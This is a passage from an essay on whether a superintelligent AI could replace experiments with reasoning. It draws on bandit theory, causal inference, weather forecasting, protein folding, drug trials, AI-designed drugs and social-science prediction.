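When tests are harmless and there are few alternatives, the agent can test them all. In the example, 200 tries of arm 2 would distinguish a mean of 0.3 from one of 0.8 with an error rate of about 0.02%. They would lower the agent's expected total reward by 40 if its belief was right, and could raise it by nearly 30,000 if the belief was wrong. But testing 10,000 alternatives this thoroughly would take 2 million rounds, so an agent with many untried plans has to rely on its model to choose which ones to test.

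A small change in action is often enough to reveal the error. The seller stuck at a price of 3 could charge 3.5 instead, where the two demand lines predict different sales. This would lower its expected revenue by only about 0.6 a day. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* describes a modified short-sighted policy that always finds the true demand model and keeps total regret below a fixed limit. This result assumes that the seller starts with a finite list of possible models that includes the true one.

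The agent can also choose partly at random. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) proves that its algorithm's uncertainty eventually shrinks to zero if the algorithm keeps choosing partly at random while it is uncertain. This works well in a bandit, but random choices are dangerous in environments with traps.

Slivkins and colleagues show that the greedy algorithm succeeds in linear problems if the features of each action vary enough from round to round. For example, a doctor who always prescribes what seems best will still learn about each drug's effects if her patients differ sufficiently. Very small variations can be enough, but the regret bounds get worse as the variations shrink. In Lipschitz problems, where trying one action teaches the agent little about distant ones, the greedy algorithm usually fails despite such variation.

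An agent whose model class doesn't include the true model needs a different remedy. The monopolist could notice that it keeps selling 2 units when it expects nearly 7, and consider a wider range of demand lines. But widening the class may also add decoys. The agent can't detect a decoy by checking its predictions against results, because it gets exactly the rewards it predicts.

Distrusting its models may not help the agent either, because aversion to the possibility that they are wrong could make it even less willing to try an unfamiliar action. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) defines equilibria for players with this aversion but leaves open whether learning would lead to them.

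Cohen and colleagues propose that a mentor, such as a person, do the exploring in dangerous environments. When their agent, Mentee, expects to learn more, it hands control to the mentor more often. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both its mentor and earlier agents with optimality guarantees.

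The mentor still bears the risk of exploring, and the agent is not guaranteed to do better than the mentor. The guarantee would therefore be weak for an agent much more capable than any human mentor. If no human has tried the best plan, the agent may never learn that it works.

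## Which uncertainty can only be resolved by experiment

Whether an agent has to try a plan to find out if it works depends on why the agent is uncertain. The answer may follow from what people already know, or be in records that nobody has analysed. In other cases, even an experiment won't help.

The agent may not know a law that governs the situation. It may know the laws but not the particular things that evolution, history or a factory happened to produce. It may know both but be unable to work out the consequences because the calculation is too long. The outcome may also depend on randomness, or on chaos that magnifies differences too small to measure in practice.

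| What the agent lacks | Thought | Passive observation | Simulation | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law | Suggests candidates and eliminates some | Often enough, if the right conditions occur naturally | Shows only what each candidate predicts | Creates conditions that don't occur naturally |
| A particular fact | Narrows the odds | Enough if the fact left a trace | Needs measured starting conditions | Reveals facts that show only in a response |
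| A costly consequence | Helps by finding a shorter method | Enough if the same thing has happened before | Helps as far as computing power allows | Replaces the calculation with a measurement |
| A chance outcome | Gives only the odds | Gives only the odds | Gives only the odds | Gives only the odds |

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist disputes the earlier claim about inferring an unknown law from three frames of a falling apple. Even Newton's law would be hard to infer, because three positions give only one estimate of acceleration. Under his inverse-square law, gravity weakens by about 3 parts in 10 million for each metre of height. Under an inverse-cube law it would weaken by about 5 parts in 10 million, and no ordinary video could show the difference. The Moon's orbit does show it, because the Moon is about 60 times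 as far from the Earth's centre as the apple. The Earth's pull there would be 3,600 times weaker under the inverse-square law and 216,000 times weaker under the inverse-cube law. Astronomers can therefore rule out the inverse-cube law just by watching the Moon.

The name of a stranger's first cat is a particular fact. An AI could guess a popular name, but to be sure it would have to ask someone or find a record.

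Working out what a known equation predicts can take too much computation. Physicists know the equation for the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the elements in table salt. But describing those electrons on a grid with only ten points in each direction takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. In a 2006 comparison, one of the most accurate practical methods was wrong by 11% about zinc oxide's band gap, the range of energies its electrons can't have. Making a crystal and measuring its band gap may be easier than calculating it accurately.

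A radioactive atom decays at a random time. Experiments can't remove this kind of uncertainty, so, as with the earlier election forecast, it causes no regret against a best policy that faces the same randomness. But randomness makes other things harder to learn. In the earlier two-armed example, trying each arm once would have been enough if the rewards had contained no noise.

### Seeing and doing

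Even unlimited records may not show what an action would do. Suppose 29% of patients take a drug, and 74% of them survive, compared with 32% of the others. The drug may cause the difference, or it may do nothing and a hidden trait may make people more likely both to take it and to survive. *A Combinatorial Solution to Causal Compatibility* (2019) uses a direct cause and a common cause as its example of two structures that can produce exactly the same data. An intervention can tell them apart. If doctors gave everybody the drug, 74% would survive if the drug causes the difference, but only 44% if the hidden trait does.

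The survival figures come from an invented example in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021), where the truth is worse than either possibility. The drug helps the quarter of the population with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors usually prescribe it for high blood pressure, which only resistant people have in this example, so most patients who take it would probably have survived anyway. Only 25% of the population would survive if everybody took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did.

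Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, observational data don't determine the effects of interventions. More observational data or computing power wouldn't help. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) builds on this theorem by measuring how far beyond observation someone has to go to tell apart models that fit the same observations. Knowing the order of events rules out some models, since survival can't cause a patient to have taken a drug earlier. But *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* (2024) explains that hidden common causes can still leave an intervention's effect ambiguous.

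The theorem applies to an agent that has only the data. As Bareinboim and colleagues note, scientists who know the mechanisms, as they may in Newtonian physics, can compute the effect of any action. Partial knowledge can also be enough. Suppose someone analysing the drug records knows that, apart from chance, doctors based their prescriptions only on blood pressure. The analyst can compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure, then average the results, weighting each blood-pressure group by its size. This gives the correct figures of 25% and 40% without an experiment. But the analyst couldn't have worked out from the drug and survival records alone how the doctors made their decisions. An agent with a good causal model can therefore learn some things from records that an agent without one could learn only by experiment.

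If the agent must experiment, it may need surprisingly few experiments. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) consider N variables, any of which may affect others. An experimenter can test whether one variable affects another by setting the first at random and leaving the second alone. Randomizing only one variable per experiment can take N − 1 experiments.

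An experimenter who can randomise many variables at once needs far fewer experiments. One way is to number the variables in binary, then randomise those with a 1 in the first digit in the first experiment, those with a 1 in the second digit in the next, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises one but not the other. Including one round of passive observation, about log₂N + 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case that many are necessary. For 1,024 variables, this means 11 experiments instead of 1,023. If the experimenter can randomise only 16 variables at a time, the number is 191.

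The passive round is useful because randomising a variable hides whatever normally influences it. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (2011) gives an example with two variables. If randomising the first has no effect on the second, the second may influence the first, or the two may be unrelated. Distinguishing these possibilities requires ordinary observations.

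These results support the suggestion in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that an AI could run several tests at once and separate the results afterwards. But Eberhardt and colleagues assume there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and that each experiment provides enough data to overcome noise. They count experiments rather than the patients or years each one requires, so 11 experiments could still take a long time.

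### Physics on a postcard

Some people argue that a superintelligence would need few experiments because our best laws of physics are short enough to fit on a postcard. In their view, scientists need experiments to find the laws, but after that experiments only save computation. Others reply that the laws describe how things change, not how they started. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out how any arrangement of atoms would behave, but it would still have to find out which arrangements make up real things, such as a dog.

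The first argument is about consequences that take a lot of computation to derive, and the second is about particular facts. The first is correct in principle, but an experiment can save an enormous amount of computation, as the salt example shows. Even people who make the argument doubt that a superintelligence could in practice learn biology by simulating a human body atom by atom. It would need good approximations, and nobody knows how accurate the best ones could be.

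The second argument is right that somebody has to measure the particulars, but measurement often involves little of the trial and error that causes regret. A laboratory can sequence an organism's genome without first trying a series of inferior treatments, and other agents can then use the result. Regret is more likely when the only way to learn a fact is to act and observe the response, as with how customers react to a price that no one has charged.

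People who make the postcard argument also make the weaker, more plausible claim that a superintelligence would still have to collect some data, but that the amount people need is a poor guide to how much it would need.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Weather forecasting combines these kinds of uncertainty. Meteorologists know the main physical laws, and satellites and weather stations measure many of the current conditions. But no computer can follow every gust of wind, and small errors grow over time.

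In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that this growth puts a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* distinguishes this idea from his better-known 1963 model, which doesn't describe how air movements of different sizes affect one another. In simple chaos, errors grow at a constant rate, so each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount. In Lorenz's 1969 proposal, errors in small movements grow much faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes seven days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest, and each earlier step takes half as long as the next. The last four steps take 13.1 days in total, and infinitely many would take only 14. Under these assumptions, no improvement in measurement could extend the forecast beyond two weeks.

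The usual two-week estimate has another origin, as Vonich and Hakim (2025) explain in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. Jule Charney and colleagues reported in 1966 that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere, and others extrapolated the two-week limit from that. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory behind the limit doesn't give the rate at which predictability declines. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting current errors in the starting conditions by 90% would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

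Neural networks that learn from about 40 years of past weather now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) finds that the European forecasting centre's network has a lead of 12 to 24 hours over its physics-based model at medium range. For example, the network's seven-day forecast is about as good as the physics-based model's six-day forecast.

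This success is surprising because an older estimate held that forecasting the weather from data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that such estimates assumed forecasters would look for past weather closely resembling today's. Neural networks instead learn general patterns, including from similar events in other regions. An estimate of how much data a task needs can therefore be far too high if it assumes a poor learning method.

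Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that these networks lack the butterfly effect. They attribute this, and much of the networks' accuracy, to training data that leave out small, fast movements. The networks learn how those movements affect large weather systems on average, without having to track the errors in them. In the Pangu-Weather family of networks, the version that predicts 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that predicts one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so accumulated model errors may explain part of the drop.

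Vonich and Hakim claim that the atmosphere is predictable for much longer than two weeks. For 732 forecasts, two starting on each day of 2020, they searched for starting conditions from which a network called GraphCast would best reproduce the weather that followed. This cut its average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of longer searches, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. But they chose the starting conditions using the later weather, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time.

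Part of the improvement came from the new starting conditions compensating for GraphCast's mistakes. After four days, they reduced the error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather. A network that lacks the butterfly effect is also weak evidence about how far that effect limits forecasts of the real atmosphere. The two-week limit now looks less certain, but Vonich and Hakim have not shown how to beat it in real time.

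The networks have also had mixed results with weather more extreme than any in their training data. *Beyond the record* (2026) compares four AI systems with the European centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. For record heat, the AI systems' error scores were 18% to 34% lower than the ensemble's two days ahead, but only 2% to 10% lower ten days ahead. For record wind two days ahead, one of the four had an error score 29% higher. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite other studies in which AI models failed to forecast unprecedented extremes.

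Forecasters achieved all this without experimenting on the atmosphere, but they only have to predict what will happen anyway. Anyone who wanted to change the weather would need to know how it responds to interventions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that simplified models trained on only some of a system's variables failed to reproduce its response to outside forces.

### Four questions for any field

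Four questions help show how much an agent in a given field would have to learn by experiment:

1. **What is unknown?** If it is a chance outcome, an experiment won't help. If it is a consequence of known laws, the agent can compare the cost of calculating it with the cost of a test.
2. **Do existing data contain the answer?** They may if people have already tried the action, or if a reliable theory connects it to actions they have tried. The agent may also need to know why people chose those actions.
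3. **What does a trial cost?** The cost is roughly the loss per trial times the number of trials, and it can be close to zero in a good simulator. If a mistake is irreversible, the agent can't make up for it later.
4. **How long does the answer take?** If each result takes five years, a thousand simultaneous trials take five years, but three trials that each depend on the last take fifteen. Faster thinking shortens this only if it removes a trial or finds an earlier sign of the result.

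## Biology and medicine

Amodei expects AI to speed up biology enormously, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite drug trials as an example of experiments that societies won't let AI developers scale up quickly. Biology is a good test of both views because better prediction has already replaced much of the laboratory work in one area of the field but very little in most others.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Scientists usually measure this shape by growing a crystal of the protein and scattering X-rays off it, which can take months or years. In 2020, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes from amino-acid sequences in CASP, a contest whose organisers keep newly measured structures secret until the entries are in. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was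 about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best entry. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from about 170,000 known structures instead of calculating them from the laws of physics. This let it handle much longer proteins than researchers had simulated in 2011, when they used a purpose-built supercomputer to model the folding of 12 small proteins atom by atom. The longest of those had only 80 amino acids. Laboratories had deposited the structures AlphaFold learned from in a public archive over half a century. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, repeating those measurements would cost about $17 billion.

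AlphaFold also used the sequences of related proteins from many species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so the sequences help show which parts of the chain are close together. Natural selection had already removed the variants that did not work. AlphaFold was much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

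Predicting protein structure was also an unusually well-posed problem. A protein's sequence mostly determines its shape, and a single measurement shows how far off a prediction is. Even so, laboratories measure thousands of structures a year. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues found in 2023 that some of AlphaFold's most confident predictions disagreed with experimental data, and they recommended treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses. Researchers also can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it would help a patient.

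### How cells respond

It is harder to predict how a cell will respond to a perturbation, a deliberate change in the activity of its genes. Biologists can turn a gene up or down and measure the expression of the others, meaning how much RNA the cell makes from each. Many drugs block the product of a single gene, so good predictions could replace many early experiments. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test.

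Several groups have trained large neural networks, called foundation models, on data from millions of cells, hoping they would learn how genes affect one another. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five of these and two other deep learning models. They used data from leukaemia cells in which an earlier team had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits.

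They compared the models with two very simple methods. One always predicts that nothing changes. The other adds the effects of the two genes on a logarithmic scale, so if one gene doubles the expression of a third gene and the other triples it, the method predicts a sixfold increase. This additive method uses no data on pairs, but all seven deep learning models had substantially larger errors than it did.

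The additive method can't predict interactions, in which two genes together have a surprising effect. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. The deep learning models were no better at finding them than the method that predicts no change. The models rarely predicted synergy, where the joint effect is larger than the sum, and correct predictions of it were even rarer.

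A simple structural assumption can also reduce the number of experiments needed. With 100 genes, the additive method predicts the results for all 4,950 possible pairs from 100 single-gene experiments. If the tested pairs are typical, the prediction has no detectable error for about 96% of the measured genes. But the other 4% are the ones that interest a researcher looking for two drugs that work unusually well together.

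In a second test, the models had to predict the effects of changing genes that had not been changed in the training experiments. None consistently did better than a linear model or than predicting the average result of those experiments. Only a linear model first trained on perturbations in a different type of cell consistently beat the other methods. Training on large collections of unperturbed cells helped very little. This fits the earlier point that observational data may not be enough to predict what an intervention would do, although poor model design could also explain the result.

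Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, but used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines. Other teams have since found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), from the drug company Pfizer, report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple method beat the best deep learning models. In *Systema*, averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets. One reason is that many perturbations share effects, such as stress on the cell, so a method can score well without distinguishing one gene from another.

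Weak comparisons made some earlier results look better than they were. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of these models in 2023, used two simple baselines designed for single genes. One assumed no change, and the other spread each gene's effect along an estimated network of genes.

Supporters of deep learning reply that the tests use the wrong scores. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that several newer comparisons have found measures on which foundation models do better, but it considers the question open. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports better predictions from a model that combines the results of many different perturbation experiments, which again suggests that the type of data matters. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats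 Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* examines a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a treatment already tested on other groups. It finds that a method without neural networks did at least as well as deep models on four datasets.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, tried to settle such questions with a public contest, the Virtual Cell Challenge of 2025. Its scientists reduced the activity of 300 genes in human stem cells, published the results for 150 and asked contestants to predict the rest. Some contestants found they could raise their scores by rescaling their predictions in ways unrelated to biology, so a high score was weak evidence of a good model of the cell.

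### What a drug trial finds out

A drug that works in cells and animals must still go through three phases of trials in people. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, counted how often drugs moved from one stage to the next between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | Main question | Share that moved on | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I, usually tens of people | What doses can people tolerate, and how long does the drug stay in the body? | 52% | 2.3 years |
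| Phase II, up to a few hundred | Does it seem to help patients, and at what dose? | 29% | 3.6 years |
| Phase III, hundreds or thousands | Does it help more than a placebo or the usual treatment, and what less common harms does it cause? | 58% | 3.3 years |
| Review by regulators | Is the evidence good enough? | 91% | 1.3 years |

About 8% of drugs that entered phase I won approval, and those that did took 10.5 years on average. Estimates vary, and Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo put the overall success rate for 2000 to 2015 at about 14%.

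Most drugs that fail in phase II or III trials either don't work well enough or aren't safe enough. Torcetrapib, a heart drug from Pfizer, shows why earlier data may not reveal these problems. People with more HDL, or "good" cholesterol, tend to have fewer heart attacks, and torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% and lowered "bad" LDL cholesterol by 25%. But in a trial of about 15,000 patients, 93 people taking the drug died, compared with 59 in the other group, and Pfizer stopped the trial in 2006. The drug also raised blood pressure, which no amount of data on patients' natural cholesterol levels could have revealed, because the effect came from the molecule itself.

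Natural variation can sometimes provide much of the information an experiment would. Helen Hobbs and colleagues reported in 2006 that people with certain mutations in a gene called PCSK9 had 28% less LDL cholesterol and an 88% lower risk of coronary heart disease. The mutations have roughly the effect that a drug against PCSK9 would have, so they can show what to expect from such a drug, much as a seller's past price changes can show how customers respond. Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that drugs whose targets have this kind of genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it.

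But the PCSK9 data didn't show how much a drug would help someone who started it late in life. In a trial of about 27,500 patients, published in 2017, a PCSK9 drug lowered LDL cholesterol by 59% but reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by only 15% over about two years. The reduction was 12% in the first year and 19% after that, so part of the benefit appeared only with time.

A better model could reduce the number of trials much more than the length of each one. At the success rates in the table, companies start about 13 phase I, 7 phase II and 2 phase III programmes for every approved drug. If better predictions doubled the success rate in phase II, companies would need only about 6 phase I and 3 phase II programmes. That would spare many patients from taking drugs that don't work. Each successful drug would still take 10.5 years unless the trials became shorter.

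Vaccine development can take much less than the usual ten years. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later. The company overlapped stages that usually follow one another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Much of the usual ten years is therefore due to money, organisation and caution. But a faster designer could hardly have shortened the 11 months, because design took almost none of that time. In the main trial, researchers gave participants two injections four weeks apart and then had to wait until enough participants caught the disease.

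Treatments for slow diseases take longer to test. A trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, published in 2022, followed about 1,800 people for 18 months and found that the drug slowed decline by 27%. The difference was less than half a point on an 18-point scale, and it would have been even harder to detect after three months.

### The first AI-designed drugs

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of drugs that AI had helped discover. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 such drugs had succeeded in phase I, and 4 of 10 in phase II. The phase I result looks much better than the industry's 52%, but the two figures are based on slightly different definitions of success, and companies also drop some drugs for commercial reasons. Ten drugs are too few to show an improvement in phase II, since 4 successes out of 10 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 12%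 and 74%.

The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the drug's target and the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap.

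Another company, Recursion, used AI to analyse images of cells and picked out a drug for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Early results in patients included hopeful signs on brain scans, but longer follow-up didn't confirm them, and the company dropped the drug in 2025. In December 2025, Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug its developers had found with the help of detailed computer simulations, had succeeded in two phase III trials. Another drug had already shown that blocking the same target helps psoriasis patients, so the developers needed to find a good molecule but not a new way to treat the disease.

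AI seems to have saved the most work before clinical trials begin. Insilico says it typically makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per project and takes about 13 months to choose one for further development, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. These are the company's own figures, and they compare its projects with industry averages for different projects. If they are right, the saving is about one and a half to three years out of the more than ten it takes to develop a drug.

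### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In a closed-loop laboratory, an algorithm chooses experiments, robots run them, and the algorithm uses the results to choose the next ones. This is a bandit problem in which mistakes are usually harmless, so the main concern is how many trials the algorithm needs.

The clearest comparison comes from 2004, when Ross King and colleagues described a "robot scientist" that worked out what yeast genes do. Its experiments cost about a hundredth as much as randomly chosen ones and about a third as much as those picked by always taking the cheapest option. The robot did about as well as people, so choosing experiments intelligently saved a lot compared with a careless search but little compared with a competent scientist.

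More recent systems have handled harder problems, but their baselines show less about how many experiments they avoided. In 2025, Huimin Zhao's laboratory at the University of Illinois described an automated system that improved an enzyme used in animal feed. It tested fewer than 500 variants in four rounds over four weeks and found one with 26 times the original activity under neutral conditions. Even a small protein has thousands of possible single changes and millions of possible pairs, so 500 tests cover a very small fraction of them. But the laboratory compared the variant with the original enzyme, and a skilled team might also have found a good variant in a few hundred tests.

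In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger search. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a test protein outside living cells, and the best result cost 40% less than the previous best published method. The system still needed the experiments, and it found a better recipe partly because robots could run so many of them.

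Other systems only propose hypotheses. José Penadés of Imperial College London asked Google's "co-scientist" about a problem in bacterial biology that his team had studied for ten years. According to Sözcü's *Yapay zekadan hızlı çözüm!*, which cites a BBC report, the tool arrived at the team's unpublished idea in two days. It also suggested one the team hadn't considered, which they then began to study. Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

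Comparing two days with ten years is misleading because the team's ten years included the experiments that showed the idea was right. New Scientist later reported that the tool had access to an earlier paper by the team that contained a key part of the answer. The tool may have saved time in thinking of a good hypothesis, but researchers still had to test it.

### Claude and the enzyme

A disputed claim from September 2026 raises the same problem. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found an unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria, with "only high-level direction" from scientists. The scientists had asked it to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

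Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 Claude agents searched public databases for 21 hours. They went through more than 200,000 enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidates and chose 20 for detailed reports. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the gene for a known enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes.

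The search required no new experiments, because the pattern was already in the databases. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* says that the same work would take an expert weeks or months, and that human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments.

Those experiments were modest. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, the team first reanalysed another group's data from 2022 and found that the repeats produce many short pieces of RNA. They then put the repeats into common laboratory bacteria and saw the same result. Nobody has yet shown what the system does, whether it can edit genes or whether the enzyme is active.

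A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for years and that his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported his statement that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he said he couldn't show that Anthropic had deliberately taken the work. He thought the information might have reached the model through training, but found it more plausible that scientists had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested in its announcement.

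Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work. Two groups could have found the same pattern independently, since the databases are public. Amodei said a team at Stanford had also described a similar but distinct system.

The dispute affects how far the case shows that AI can do without earlier research. If Mestre's findings influenced the search, Claude benefited from a prior that took someone else years to build. If they did not, 21 hours of searching replaced the analysis that led to the pattern, but probably not the rest of the Copenhagen group's work. In either case, the experiments that would show what the system does are still to come.

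The history of CRISPR suggests how long experiments and clinical trials could take. Japanese researchers noticed repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987. In 2005, several groups found that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, and suggested that the repeats were part of an immune system. Researchers could find these matches by computer once databases contained enough viral sequences, so an AI might have made the connection sooner. Experiments confirmed the idea in 2007. In 2012, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed that scientists could program the system to cut chosen DNA. Regulators first approved a treatment based on it in 2023.

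### What still takes experiments

Better models have greatly reduced the need to measure protein structures, at least where an approximate shape is enough. They have probably also reduced the number of molecules that chemists must make before a trial. But they have not yet clearly reduced the number of trials per approved drug, and they have barely shortened the waiting within a trial.

Much of what remains could change. Models of cells may do poorly because biologists have tested only a small fraction of possible perturbations, and robots could test many more. Yuval Elani of Imperial College told Scripps News that robots are still far from doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. That limit comes from present machines rather than from biology. Companies could also recruit patients faster, and regulators could allow more trial stages to overlap.

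An AI might shorten the wait by finding an early sign of a later benefit. Doctors can judge an HIV drug within weeks by measuring the amount of virus in the blood, without waiting to see who becomes ill. But researchers first had to follow patients for much longer to confirm that less virus meant better health. The early signs for the cholesterol drug torcetrapib were excellent but misleading. An agent might have avoided this mistake if it had understood the whole mechanism, including the drug's other effects on the body.

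Rare harms are harder to predict without testing, because they may depend on differences between people that nobody has measured. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. A side effect that affects one person in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of appearing in a trial of that size. A trial would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including even one case. A model that predicted who was at risk could cut that number sharply, but building it would require data from people who had already reacted badly to similar drugs, or a much better understanding of the body than anyone has today.

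## Markets, institutions and human behaviour

Governments can rarely try out a new tax or school system before adopting it, though companies test small changes to their websites on millions of people. An agent that could predict how people respond would need fewer trials of either kind.

### Individual lives

In 2017, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 research teams tried to predict how the lives of American children and their families would turn out (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). The teams received data on 4,242 families, each with a child born around 2000. The data covered the child's life from birth to age 9, with 12,942 variables per family from sources such as interviews with parents and teachers and vocabulary tests. For half the families, the teams also saw six outcomes at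 age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect accuracy. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than with guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race, education and marital status, plus a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, at age 9.

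The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They tended to predict poorly for the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes.

To find out why, researchers interviewed 40 of the families in depth. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) divides the error into irreducible error and learning error. Irreducible error is what no method could remove using the same variables. For example, if a parent died when the child was 12, data that stopped at age 9 couldn't show it. Learning error comes from having too few examples. The teams knew the outcomes of only about 2,100 families and had roughly six times as many variables.

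Data on more families would reduce the learning error, and better measurements would reduce the error that is irreducible with these data. The organisers also withheld genetic and geographic information for privacy reasons. The challenge therefore shows how little of a child's future can be predicted from these records, but it doesn't limit what an agent with better records could predict.

An agent also does not need to predict individual lives to choose a good policy. Suppose half of all children get a tutor, and this raises their grades by a tenth of a standard deviation. Tutoring then accounts for only 0.25% of the variation in grades, so knowing whether a child had a tutor hardly helps to predict that child's grades. Yet a randomised trial with 4,000 children would have nearly a 90% chance of detecting the benefit. The remaining variation means that the trial must be larger, but it causes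 no regret once the agent knows that tutoring works.

### Forecasting experiments

Language models predict average responses much better than the teams predicted individual lives. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. In a simple experiment of this kind, some participants read a message, others don't, and all answer the same questions. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as various imaginary Americans would, then compared its average answers across the versions of each experiment to predict the effects. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

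Memory probably doesn't explain GPT-4's success. It could have learned some of the results from its training data, but the correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when its training ended. That correlation also counts against the strong form of Reed's claim that nobody can simulate preferences before people choose, since some of the messages were presumably new to participants.

The researchers published an expanded version in Nature in July 2026. The correlations remained strong, but taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* reports that GPT-4 overestimated effect sizes roughly twofold, as human forecasters also tended to do. The economist Steve Bickley points out that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone. GPT-4 was much less accurate on a second set of 15 very large studies, though still about as good as the pooled forecasts of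 experts.

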